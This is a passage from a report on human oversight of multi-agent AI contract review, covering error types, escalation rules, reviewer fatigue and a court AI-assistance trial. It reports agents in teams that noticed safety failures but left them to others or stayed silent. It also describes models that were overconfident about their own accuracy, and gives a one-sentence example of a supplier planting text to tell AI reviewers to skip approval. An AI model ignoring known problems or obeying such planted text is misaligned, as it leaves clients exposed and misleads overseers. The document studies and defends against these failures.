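- They confirmed that a sponsor could review a manuscript before publication but did not check that it had the required 30 days.
- They passed a services agreement that met one of two conditions when the guideline required both.
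- They assumed that a confidentiality agreement had a purpose because such agreements normally do, when the guideline required the text to define it.

LegalOn reports only how often its product won comparisons on these provisions, between 61% and 74%, so it is unclear how often the models failed. Other tests support the point that models find it harder to notice what is missing. Narayanan and Singh's models wrote liability limits that read well but had no exceptions for fraud or breach of confidentiality. The small Japanese-law model described in *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) scored 83% when it drafted a contract from a list of agreed terms. When it had to find the risks in a single clause and suggest a response, it covered only 24% of the points that a committee of specialists had made. The two scores measure different things, but so large a gap suggests that the model is much better at carrying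 out instructions than at identifying risks.

An edit can also be correct on its own but conflict with another section. Suppose the agents raise the supplier's liability limit to "24 months' fees", which should come to $200,000. Forty pages later, the contract defines "fees" as amounts the buyer has already paid. If the buyer pays monthly, the limit after three months is only $25,000. The redline matches the playbook, so the approver would find the problem only by reading the definitions. Models were weak at connecting clauses in this way in *COMPACT*, the test described earlier.

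Models also add risk by making longer edits than lawyers do. In RedlineBench, the lawyers' edits averaged 101 characters, while the models' averaged between 318 and 518. Models tended to replace whole blocks of text where a lawyer would change a phrase. The approver then has more wording to compare with the rest of the contract, and more places where a useful qualification may have been lost.

The hardest error to see is a lawful, well-drafted term that is wrong for the deal, because nothing in the contract reveals it. To catch it, the lawyer has to know what the company needs, how badly it wants the deal and what the other side has already conceded. In one of Harvey's new contract tasks, for example, the agent has to respond to a heavily negotiated services agreement, and some of the earlier concessions appear only in emails.

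RedlineBench gives the best evidence on such errors. Its three scenarios involve a small software company negotiating with much larger customers over four turns. The models did worst on the first turn, when they had to decide what to raise in a clean draft. GPT-5.5 met 30% of the criteria on that turn, and the other three models met 18–23%. On later turns, all four met between 50% and 59%. The lawyers agreed with one another most about the first turn, so differences in taste don't fully explain the low scores.

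**Models also accepted too many of the other side's edits.** They met 80–99% of the criteria where the lawyers would have accepted the edit, but 6–50% where the lawyers would have pushed back. In one scenario the small company had to win the deal, which would explain some leniency, but the bias also appeared in the other two scenarios. An approver who looks only at the agents' own redlines could miss these mistakes, because they are in the counterparty's edits that the agents left unchanged.

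AI's judgement is sometimes at least as good as a lawyer's. In the high-risk scenarios in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study, 83% of drafts from specialised legal tools and 55% of those from general tools contained explicit risk warnings, while none of the lawyers' drafts did. In one case the tools warned that a penalty clause might be unenforceable under New York law. The lawyers were better at understanding what the client wanted and at avoiding needless concessions. Agents are therefore likely to help an approver more with general legal risks than with the priorities of a particular deal.

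### Errors that come from teamwork

Some errors arise because several agents share the job. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures they observed into three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The earlier example of a dangerous clause that no playbook rule covers is a design fault. Coordination would fail if two workers each left the exemption for data breaches to the other, and checking would be inadequate if no agent read the merged contract as a whole.

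*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured what can go wrong when a team of agents does a job instead of one agent. The study tested five Claude models, each alone and in teams of copies of the same model. The jobs were two pieces of software and ten consulting proposals, so the findings apply to contracts only by analogy.

The first job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating enough patients to reach 95% cost more than $1,000 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and saving money. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders could not message one another.

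With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two other models. The second job was a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. On the consulting proposals, some of which were for ethically dubious projects, the team's work was clearly less ethical than the single agent's with Opus 4.1, but most other models showed smaller differences. A company therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from how well its model does alone, or from how the team did on another task.

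Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem but assigned it to a colleague, argued that it did not need fixing or said nothing. The differences in testing, noticing and repair accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the recommender gap, and the 16% was not statistically significant.

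If every agent on a team stays within its assignment, there may be nobody checking the draft as a whole. Developers train agents to stay within their assignments, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work without permission could cause other problems.

Several plausible remedies did not work reliably. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone. They then repeated each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In separate versions, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for safety or told coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped two of the models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

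The most dependable remedy combined two changes. The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and authorized to change any part of it. The manager also wrote a safety specification before dividing the work and shared it with all the coders. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the models.

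| Change to the team | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The combination did better than a single agent on the sepsis task. On the recommender, it recovered only about two-thirds of the loss, and the safety lead alone had almost no effect. The specification seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious, since it did not lead them to test the program more often.

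A contract team could copy this arrangement by adding an agent that has no playbook rule of its own, reads the whole merged contract and may edit any clause. All the agents would also receive a short statement of what the deal must protect. Harvey's lead agent already checks the combined work, but it also divides up the job, so it is more like the project manager in the experiment. Sending safety concerns to that manager did not close the gap. Only a test on contracts could show whether a separate agent would do better.

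Errors in contracts are also harder to catch than errors in code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, point out that agents do well in software because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to judge the output. The coders could have run their program and counted the patients it missed, though the teams often failed to do so. A contract team has no such test, and a bad clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later.

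The framework divides multi-agent systems by how much the agents are under common control. A company's own contract team is the easiest case, because one organisation controls every agent and can appoint a safety lead or rewrite the instructions. If the counterparty also negotiates through agents, neither company can correct the other's agents, so the two would need to agree on rules.

### Why a second agent is a weak check

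Having another agent check the draft can reduce errors. Suppose the drafting agent gets 10% of clauses wrong and the checking agent misses 10% of those errors. If their mistakes are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of all clauses are still wrong after the check.

The mistakes will not be independent if both agents run on the same model. Both may overlook the same kind of missing exception or misread a definition in the same way. Suppose the checker repeats half of the drafter's errors and still misses 10% of the rest. Of the 100 errors, 50 pass through, and the checker misses 5 of the other 50. That leaves 55 errors, or 5.5% of all clauses.

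In general, let d be the share of clauses that the drafter gets wrong, s the share of those errors that the checker automatically repeats, and c the share of the remaining errors that it misses. The share of clauses still wrong after the check is:

d × [s + (1 − s) × c]

The formula also shows that reducing shared errors helps more here than making the checker more careful. If the checker becomes ten times more careful, so that c falls from 10% to 1%, the result only drops from 5.5% to about 5.1%. If shared errors are reduced from half to a tenth and c stays at 10%, the result drops to 1.9%.

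The value of one half is only an illustration, and the real figure will vary with the models and the contract. The reviewers in *Aligning AI Teams* ran on the same model as the coders, so their failure is consistent with a high figure, although diffusion of responsibility could also explain it. Using different models should help, but probably not enough to make the errors independent. In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026), three models decided what insurance contracts covered in 58 scenarios. For most of the models, the three most complex contracts were all among the five that caused the most errors. The models also tended to answer, wrongly, that a contract denied cover when it had no clause about the situation.

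A company can estimate the overlap for its own system by planting known errors in old contracts and counting how many get past both agents. It can also give the checker a different job from the drafter's. For example, the checker could receive only the final contract and a question, such as how much the supplier would owe after a data breach in month three. It would then have to work out the answer itself, whereas a checker that reads the drafter's memo may follow the reasoning in it.

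AI models graded many of the tests and, like GPT-5 in the contract revision experiments, may miss the same problems as the systems they grade. This risk is smaller where lawyers wrote the criteria in advance, as in RedlineBench and Harvey's benchmark, because the criteria specify what to check. LegalOn's comparison carries a greater risk because a model used its own judgment to choose the better of two reviews.

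## Which decisions go to a human

A lawyer who had to review every proposal from the agents would have little time for the difficult ones, but if the agents sent too few, errors would reach the counterparty. A company therefore has to decide where the system stops for a lawyer's review, what the lawyer can do there and which proposals can go through without review.

### Where the system can stop

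*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines human checkpoints as points where a system pauses to get a person's permission, clarification or other input. A contract review can include five kinds, illustrated below with examples from the software contract described earlier.

| What the person decides on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before the agents start | Ask for 24 months' fees and the data breach exemption in the first round | The agents may carry out a good plan badly |
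| Each proposed edit | Change "6" to "24" in the liability clause | The lawyer doesn't see clauses that the agents left alone |
| The whole document | Read the merged draft | Small errors are easy to miss in a long text |
| An act outside the organisation | Send the redline to the supplier, or sign the contract | The person who clicks "send" may not have read the draft |
| A question from an unsure agent | Will the software hold customers' personal data? | The agent asks only about problems it has noticed |

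Approving a plan takes little time, and it can stop a wrong approach before the agents turn it into 40 edits. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take one action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Part of that gap must exist because most single commands are routine and deserve approval. In contract work, approving the plan also lets a lawyer choose which issues to raise in a clean draft, which is where the models in RedlineBench did worst.

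Approving edits one at a time gives the lawyer the most control over wording but focuses attention on what the agents changed. Only the whole-document gate gives the lawyer a good chance of finding a missing clause or two edits that conflict. The gate on outside acts matters most, because the company can still undo everything that happened before it.

In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a baseline in which agents read freely, one person approves low-risk changes, and riskier actions such as payments and external messages get stricter approval, sometimes from several people. A legal department could let agents search the contract without asking, have one lawyer approve the edits, and require a second signature before an unusual concession goes out.

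A gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers. AWS advises passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, and otherwise defaulting to a safe option, usually blocking the action. If the system instead sent the redline when the deadline passed, it would be at level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the system acts unless a person objects in time.

An agent can ask people for facts that are not in the contract. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped during a task, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, although Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments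 and may ask unnecessary questions. An agent that misreads a definition without recognizing any uncertainty will not ask about it, so questions can only supplement the fixed gates.

### Confirming an action or taking it back

The approver at a gate may have more options than yes and no. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, a guide to a popular toolkit for building agents, lists four responses: approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer the agent's question.

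Amazon's agent platform distinguishes confirming an action from taking it back to change it. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains the difference with the example of an employee who asks an agent to book three days off.

With user confirmation, the agent shows the employee the request it is about to submit, and the employee clicks "confirm" or "reject". If the employee confirms, the agent submits the request unchanged.

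With return of control, the agent prepares the request but does not submit it. It passes the details to the company's own application, which shows the employee a form. If the employee notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, they can change the date before the application submits the request.

AWS closed the original platform to new customers in July 2026. Its successor, AgentCore, keeps the second method under another name, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. The agent hands the proposed action to the developer's application and waits for a result.

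Suppose the agents propose a liability limit of 24 months' fees and the lawyer would rather ask for 18. With simple confirmation, the lawyer has to reject the edit, explain why and check a new version. Return of control lets the lawyer change the figure to 18 and release the result. Contract work needs return of control because a lawyer who can only accept or reject will be tempted to accept wording that is nearly right.

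However, the agents have not checked what the lawyer typed. In the time-off example, the agent confirms that three days fit within the employee's balance of five. If the employee then changes the request to 100 days, only the application's own check can stop it. A contract has the same problem if the lawyer changes the clause to 18 months but the order form still mentions 24. The system should repeat its consistency checks after the lawyer's last edit and before the document goes out.

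### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide which proposals need human review. Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, L the average loss if a wrong one goes out, d the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, and c the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the company pays c, and the reviewer still misses a share 1 − d of the errors. The review is worthwhile when the second total is lower:

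c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

Subtracting the remaining loss from both sides gives:

p × d × L > c

The left side is how much a review lowers the expected loss, so the company should pay for the review when that amount is more than the review costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) makes the same comparison for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

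Suppose that a review costs $50 of a lawyer's time. The other figures below are also invented.

| Proposal | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Value of review if the lawyer catches 80% | Value if a tired lawyer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the liability fallback | 5% | $100,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Edit the assignment clause | 2% | $5,000 | $80 | $40 |
| Change the formatting | 1% | $200 | $1.60 | $0.80 |

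An alert lawyer should review the liability fallback and the assignment clause but not the formatting edit. A tired lawyer's review of the assignment clause is worth only $40, which is less than it costs. Even with an alert lawyer, a company loses about $48 on each formatting edit it sends for approval. If those requests tire the lawyer, they also reduce the value of every later review.

L is an average, so it must account for how likely a loss is. A low liability limit costs the buyer nothing unless the supplier causes a large loss. If there were only a one in ten chance of losing $100,000, L would be $10,000 and the review would be worth $400, still eight times its cost. Formatting just as clearly doesn't need human review. A company needs careful estimates only for clauses between these extremes, such as assignment, where lowering L from $5,000 to $3,000 would reduce the value of the review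 to $48.

The cost of checking also depends on how the company groups the work. Checking 40 formatting edits together prevents $64 of expected loss, so it is worth doing if a lawyer can do it for $50. The lawyer can still check edits that don't justify a separate review as part of the final reading of the document.

#### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a reviewer never spoils a correct draft. Lonkar does not assume this, and recommends counting correct output that a reviewer needlessly changes separately from errors caught and errors missed. Let f be the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct proposal, and suppose that a spoiled proposal costs as much as an uncaught error. The condition becomes:

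p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × L > c

If the lawyer spoils 1% of correct assignment clauses, this costs about $49 per review on average and reduces the review's value from $80 to $31, below its $50 cost. Even rare mistakes by the reviewer matter when the agents are nearly always right, because there are far more correct proposals to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

*Queue & AI* (2026) counts the cost of a review as the reviewer's time plus the delay to other work waiting for the same person. Ten minutes on an assignment clause might cost $50 in a quiet week and much more at the end of a quarter, when a dozen sales are waiting for the same lawyer, so fewer drafts justify a review at busy times. In the paper's model, each extra minute of checking removes less risk than the one before, so the reviewer should spend longest on the riskiest drafts and no time on those below a certain risk.

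Reviewers therefore have more options than checking everything or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how AI reviewers choose among these options, in 540 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Looking up one item took 3 minutes, a full check took 27, and each missed error added 10 hours. If a full check finds every error, it saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewers did check more as the stated error rate rose. At 5%, where a full check was only slightly better than none, 54% of them checked every line. They used partial checks too rarely, although this made little difference in that task. A lawyer in the same position could read the liability, data and termination clauses closely and skip the rest.

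Errors can also spread. If an agent gets the definition of "fees" wrong, every clause that relies on it is wrong too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a formula for the average cost per action:

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is again the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action considered on its own, and β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, β is zero, and the company should review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is less than c. If they do spread, the value of a with the lowest total cost is (c − h) / (2βh), as long as that lies between 0 and 1.

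In the worked example, when the harm is about a third of the review cost, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed and check the rest. When the harm is 80% of the review cost, it should leave only 8% unreviewed. Once the harm exceeds the cost, it should review everything. Some reviews are worthwhile even when the harm is less than the review cost, because they stop an error before other work depends on it.

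The model assumes that a review removes all the harm and treats the actions as interchangeable. A lawyer who checks a fifth of the edits can do better than a random selection by starting with edits to the definitions, since other clauses rely on them.

### Estimating the chance of an error

The best source for p is the company's own record of how often lawyers corrected the agents' proposals, kept separately for each type of clause. The correction rate is lower than the true error rate because lawyers miss some errors. If they corrected 4% of liability edits and caught 80% of the errors, the true error rate was about 5%. The record also needs to separate real errors from changes of style, and it will have few examples of unusual clauses.

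Asking the agent how confident it is might fill the gaps. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied whether models know when to ask for help. Under their rule, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. This is the same as the rule above if the reviewer catches every error.

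The researchers tested eight models on past human decisions, mainly about hotel cancellations, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, not from a stated percentage.

Models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation. On average, the models estimated their own accuracy at between 76% and 97%, but their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some comments. A contract agent could likewise report a believable overall confidence but be far too sure of its liability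 edits.

The models also differed in how readily they asked for help. GPT-5-mini tended to act on its own once it was more than 53% likely to be right, while the smaller GPT-5-nano usually asked for help unless it was more than 91% likely to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. A company that changes the model behind its agents could therefore get far more or far fewer requests for help, even if its instructions stay the same.

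GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about whether to escalate rose from 65% to 87% when it received the relative costs and had more time to reason. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made almost no mistakes after training on worked examples, even on a task it had not seen in training. But these prompts all included a figure for the prediction's likely accuracy. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

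These results suggest that a model can apply an escalation rule well if someone gives it p, but is less reliable when it has to estimate p itself. The models were smaller than today's best and none of the tasks was legal, so the exact figures don't apply to contracts. A company can run the same test on its own agents by comparing their confidence with the lawyers' later corrections for each type of clause.

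AWS recommends that ordinary code, not an AI model, make the final decision about how risky an action is. The model can add its own assessment, but untrusted text can mislead it. For example, a supplier might hide a sentence in its draft telling AI reviewers that the liability clause is standard and needs no approval. A rule in the code that sends every change to liability, price or data protection to a lawyer would still apply.

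Written rules cover only the risks that somebody thought of. A sensible system therefore sends a proposal to a person if a written rule requires it or the agent is unsure, and doesn't let a confident agent override the rule.

### Why more escalation can let more errors through

The lawyer's catch rate depends on how many requests they have already handled, so a cautious company can ask for too many approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this problem for a coding agent, but no equivalent study exists for contracts.

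Turan labelled 125 possible actions by hand, such as installing a package or deleting files, and deliberately included many hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never run. A set of rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen cut-off ran automatically and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, so moving the cut-off changed the share that the reviewer saw.

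The simulated reviewer made no mistakes until the number of requests reached a set capacity. After that, reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reached that minimum after 65 requests. The table shows how many of the dangerous actions (those that needed approval or should never run) got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was escalated |
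|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, escalating everything meant 125 requests, and the reviewer was at minimum reliability for almost half of them. At the best setting, the reviewer saw only 80 requests. Some dangerous actions then ran without review, but the reviewer caught enough of the others to make up for it.

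Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. Reviewers in the simulation get much worse with each request, so it is not surprising that fewer requests can be safer. The result shows what would follow if lawyers tired in this way, but a legal department can't use it to decide how many edits to escalate. The best share to escalate, in particular, won't transfer, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, and a routine contract should contain a much smaller share of serious errors.

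The advice still depends on whether the reviewer is assumed to get tired. Before adding fatigue, Turan had calculated the best policy by treating a forbidden action that slipped through as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary request. With a perfect reviewer, that policy was to escalate almost everything. A company that plans its gates without allowing for fatigue will tend to reach the same conclusion.

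The simulation also raised the problem of what counts as risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real lawyers may differ less or more than these roles did, but a legal department needs written rules so that the decision doesn't depend on who is on duty. The rules need to cover, for example, whether a supplier's offer of 18 months' fees goes to the general counsel.

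Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person, with separate limits for different levels of risk. They suggest tracking how long requests wait, how quickly people approve them and how often they overrule the agents. They also propose adding known errors to some requests, because otherwise the company doesn't know what the reviewer should have caught. For contracts, this could mean planting a wrong liability cap in a draft and removing it before the draft is sent. If the catch rate drops after the thirtieth request, the company can set the limit there and add a second lawyer or let the remaining drafts wait until morning.

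### How companies relax approval

As a company comes to trust its agents more, it can relax approval in several ways. The simplest is to replace individual approvals with spot checks. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide for users of its automation software, gives the example of a new workflow in which a person approves every action for the first few runs, before a switch to full automation "once trusted".

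A few contracts without errors are very weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n independent contracts contain no error is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible is the q that makes this chance 5%. After five contracts with no error, the rate could still be as high as 45%. After 300 contracts with no serious error, the rate of serious errors is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For a sample this large, dividing 3 by the number of contracts gives nearly the same answer.

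That calculation assumes that the checkers find every serious error. If they catch only half, a true error rate of 2% looks like 1%, so 300 clean contracts show only that the true rate is below about 2%. Lonkar also emphasises that the upper limit on the error rate never reaches zero, however many contracts pass the check.

This limit and the earlier rule together determine how much evidence a company needs before it stops reviewing a type of clause. A review costs more than it saves when the error rate p is below c / (d × L). For the assignment clause, with a $50 review and a catch rate of 80%, this break-even rate is 1.25%, and about 300 checked clauses without an error are enough to conclude that p is lower. For the liability fallback, the break-even rate is 0.0625%, and it would take about 6,000 clean checks. Few companies negotiate that many comparable contracts, so most will have no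 statistical basis for dropping the lawyer's review of liability.

The contracts in the sample must also resemble those that will go unchecked. Lonkar points out that invoices from one supplier may not be independent. Similarly, 300 agreements based on ten customers' templates provide less evidence than 300 with different wording. When the company changes its playbook or the vendor changes the model, the old results may no longer apply and the count should start again.

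Spot checks should continue after that, mostly to measure the error rate. Checking one contract in ten can stop at most a tenth of the errors. But if the error rate rose to 5%, reviewers checking 100 out of 1,000 contracts would probably find about four errors, enough to bring back full review.

#### Accepting compliant contracts automatically

Some companies skip human approval when a contract meets their rules. Dynamic Business' *The best AI contract review tools in 2026*, a November guide to 49 products, reports that AI platforms can now approve compliant agreements without a human. It recommends one of them, LawGeex, for approving large volumes of routine agreements.

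Standard confidentiality agreements are a reasonable place to start accepting contracts without human review, since the likely loss is small and the company signs many of them. However, nobody would catch a clause wrongly marked as compliant, or a dangerous term that no rule covers, before the contract binds the company. A company can reduce both risks by automatically accepting a contract only when its text, apart from names and dates, matches a version that a lawyer has already approved, and sending all others to a person.

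#### Limiting each agent's authority

A company can decide in advance how far an agent may go, instead of approving its actions one by one. In *Legal AI Agents Need Matter-Specific Authority Budgets* (LawFuel, 2026), Tsipursky proposes an "authority budget", a limit on what an agent may do on a legal matter without a person's approval. For example, an agent may prepare a court filing but not submit it, and a billing agent may flag anomalies but not move money. Tsipursky compares this to a junior lawyer, who may review documents in a case but has no authority to settle it.

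For the software contract, the budget might let an agent insert any preferred term and draft the fallback of 12 months' fees, but not offer that fallback to the supplier. A budget for the whole deal could also keep an agent from conceding several permitted fallbacks at once, for example by letting it draft only one per round without asking a person.

AWS describes a similar method that lets a reviewer approve a pattern once, after which actions that match it go ahead. It advises companies to keep each standing approval narrow, make it easy to revoke, and either exclude high-risk actions or require fresh confirmation at set intervals. "Change 30 days to 72 hours in the breach reporting clause" would be narrow enough, but "Accept all edits to data protection clauses" would be too broad because the lawyer would no longer review any edits to those clauses.

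Software should enforce these limits, because an instruction in a prompt works only if the agent follows it. AWS's newer platform lets one written policy give an agent authority over routine cases and require a person's approval for exceptions. If one rule permits an action and another forbids it, the prohibition takes precedence. An agent with general permission to send redlines still could not send one that lowers the liability limit if another rule forbids it.

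#### What experienced users do

The best evidence on how people relax approval in practice comes from software. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

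Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which fits that interpretation. But another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many errors either group missed, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

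By August 2026, Anthropic had decided to make automatic checks the default in Claude Code for most individual and small-team plans. A separate model blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible and lets the rest proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

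Lawyers could supervise the drafting stage in the same way, watching the agents' results arrive and stepping in when an edit looks wrong. But even if a legal department has stopped approving individual edits, a person needs to approve the redline before it is sent, because sending it is hard to undo. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions in its wider sample of agents appeared irreversible, and its example was sending an email to a customer, which is much like sending a redline outside the company.

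## How well people catch the AI's mistakes

The calculations above assumed that an alert lawyer catches 80% of the agents' errors and a tired one 40%. Those rates were invented, and measured ones are scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the New York court system's rules on AI and the research that could support them. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail but not how likely a reviewer is to notice. If so, there is no published catch rate for practising lawyers who review AI redlines. The closest experiment used law students and court files.

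### The Los Angeles trial

When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. In Los Angeles, debtors respond in only 6% of debt cases, so there is rarely an opponent to point out defects in the creditor's paperwork. Staff at the county's Superior Court review up to 30,000 requests a year, spending about four minutes on each to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

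Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first looked at how well people review requests for default judgments without AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as missing proof of who owned the debt. An AI assistant could therefore improve on current practice even if its users missed some of its errors.

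The researchers, most of them at Stanford, built such an assistant with the court's judges and attorneys. It checks a case file against seven requirements. For each, an AI model picks out relevant quotes and tables, and software confirms that they appear in the file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and attaches the quotes, which the user can view highlighted on the original page.

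To test the assistant, the team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with files averaging about 55 pages and up to ten minutes for each case. Three trained research assistants had already reviewed each case separately, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, getting about 94% of requirements right instead of 88%. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

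The published rates allow a rough count of each kind of error. The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group, or about 1,430 decisions.

| | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 165 | 106 | 90 |
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | – | 14 |
| Valid filings wrongly rejected | 143 | – | 76 |

Most of the fall in total errors came from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant also found more of the defects, 84% compared with 75% for those without it.

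The students also improved only slightly on the AI. They made 90 errors where the AI alone would have made 106, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet Worledge and colleagues report that users caught most of the AI's mistakes. If they corrected more than half of the 106, fewer than 53 remained, so at least 37 of the 90 errors must have occurred where the AI was right and the student overruled it or ran out of time.

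The students' catch rate was therefore above 50%, but they also changed about 3% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. In the earlier example of the assignment clause, doing this to only 1% of correct answers made a review cost more than it saved. A company that counts only the errors its lawyers catch will overestimate the value of their review.

The students also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that the unaided group judged correctly. There were only a few such cases per requirement, but they occurred across requirements, even though every recommendation came with quotes they could check.

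The assistant's effect on finding defects was uneven. The share of violations that students found rose from 61% to 94% for the rule that a creditor must not ask for more money than it claimed in its original complaint. For defects in the evidence of the debtor's address, the share fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of a single review. The researchers caution that even the large rise reflects only one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same files. The trial gives good evidence of better accuracy overall but cannot show which kinds of defect an assistant helps people find.

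### How contracts differ from the court files

The students worked with one assistant and answered factual questions, such as whether a sworn statement supports the amount owed. The website listed every question, and the answers were in the file. An approver reviewing a team's redlines has to notice clauses that no playbook rule covers and edits in different sections that conflict with each other. The approver must also judge whether a lawful term suits the deal, which can't be looked up in a file.

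Missing clauses are a particular problem because they leave no redline. Williams argues that a reviewer can find one only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to save. The Los Angeles website partly avoided this by asking about each requirement in turn. A playbook does the same for the terms it covers, and an approver's catch rate is likely to be lowest for terms the playbook leaves out.

A company's lawyers could do better than the students because they may have negotiated hundreds of similar contracts, while the students were new to debt cases. But the students used the assistant for only one session, and Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on it too much over weeks or months. They plan a year-long study with the court. They also mention a test of another legal tool by four practising software lawyers, which measured the time saved but didn't quantify the change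 in accuracy.

### When review is weak

Research outside law shows how easily people accept wrong suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

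Attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how well participants caught errors than age, sex or other demographic factors. Participants who were sceptical of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier found errors more reliably than those who were enthusiastic. A legal department might therefore do better to give the final review to a lawyer who distrusts the agents than to one who championed them.

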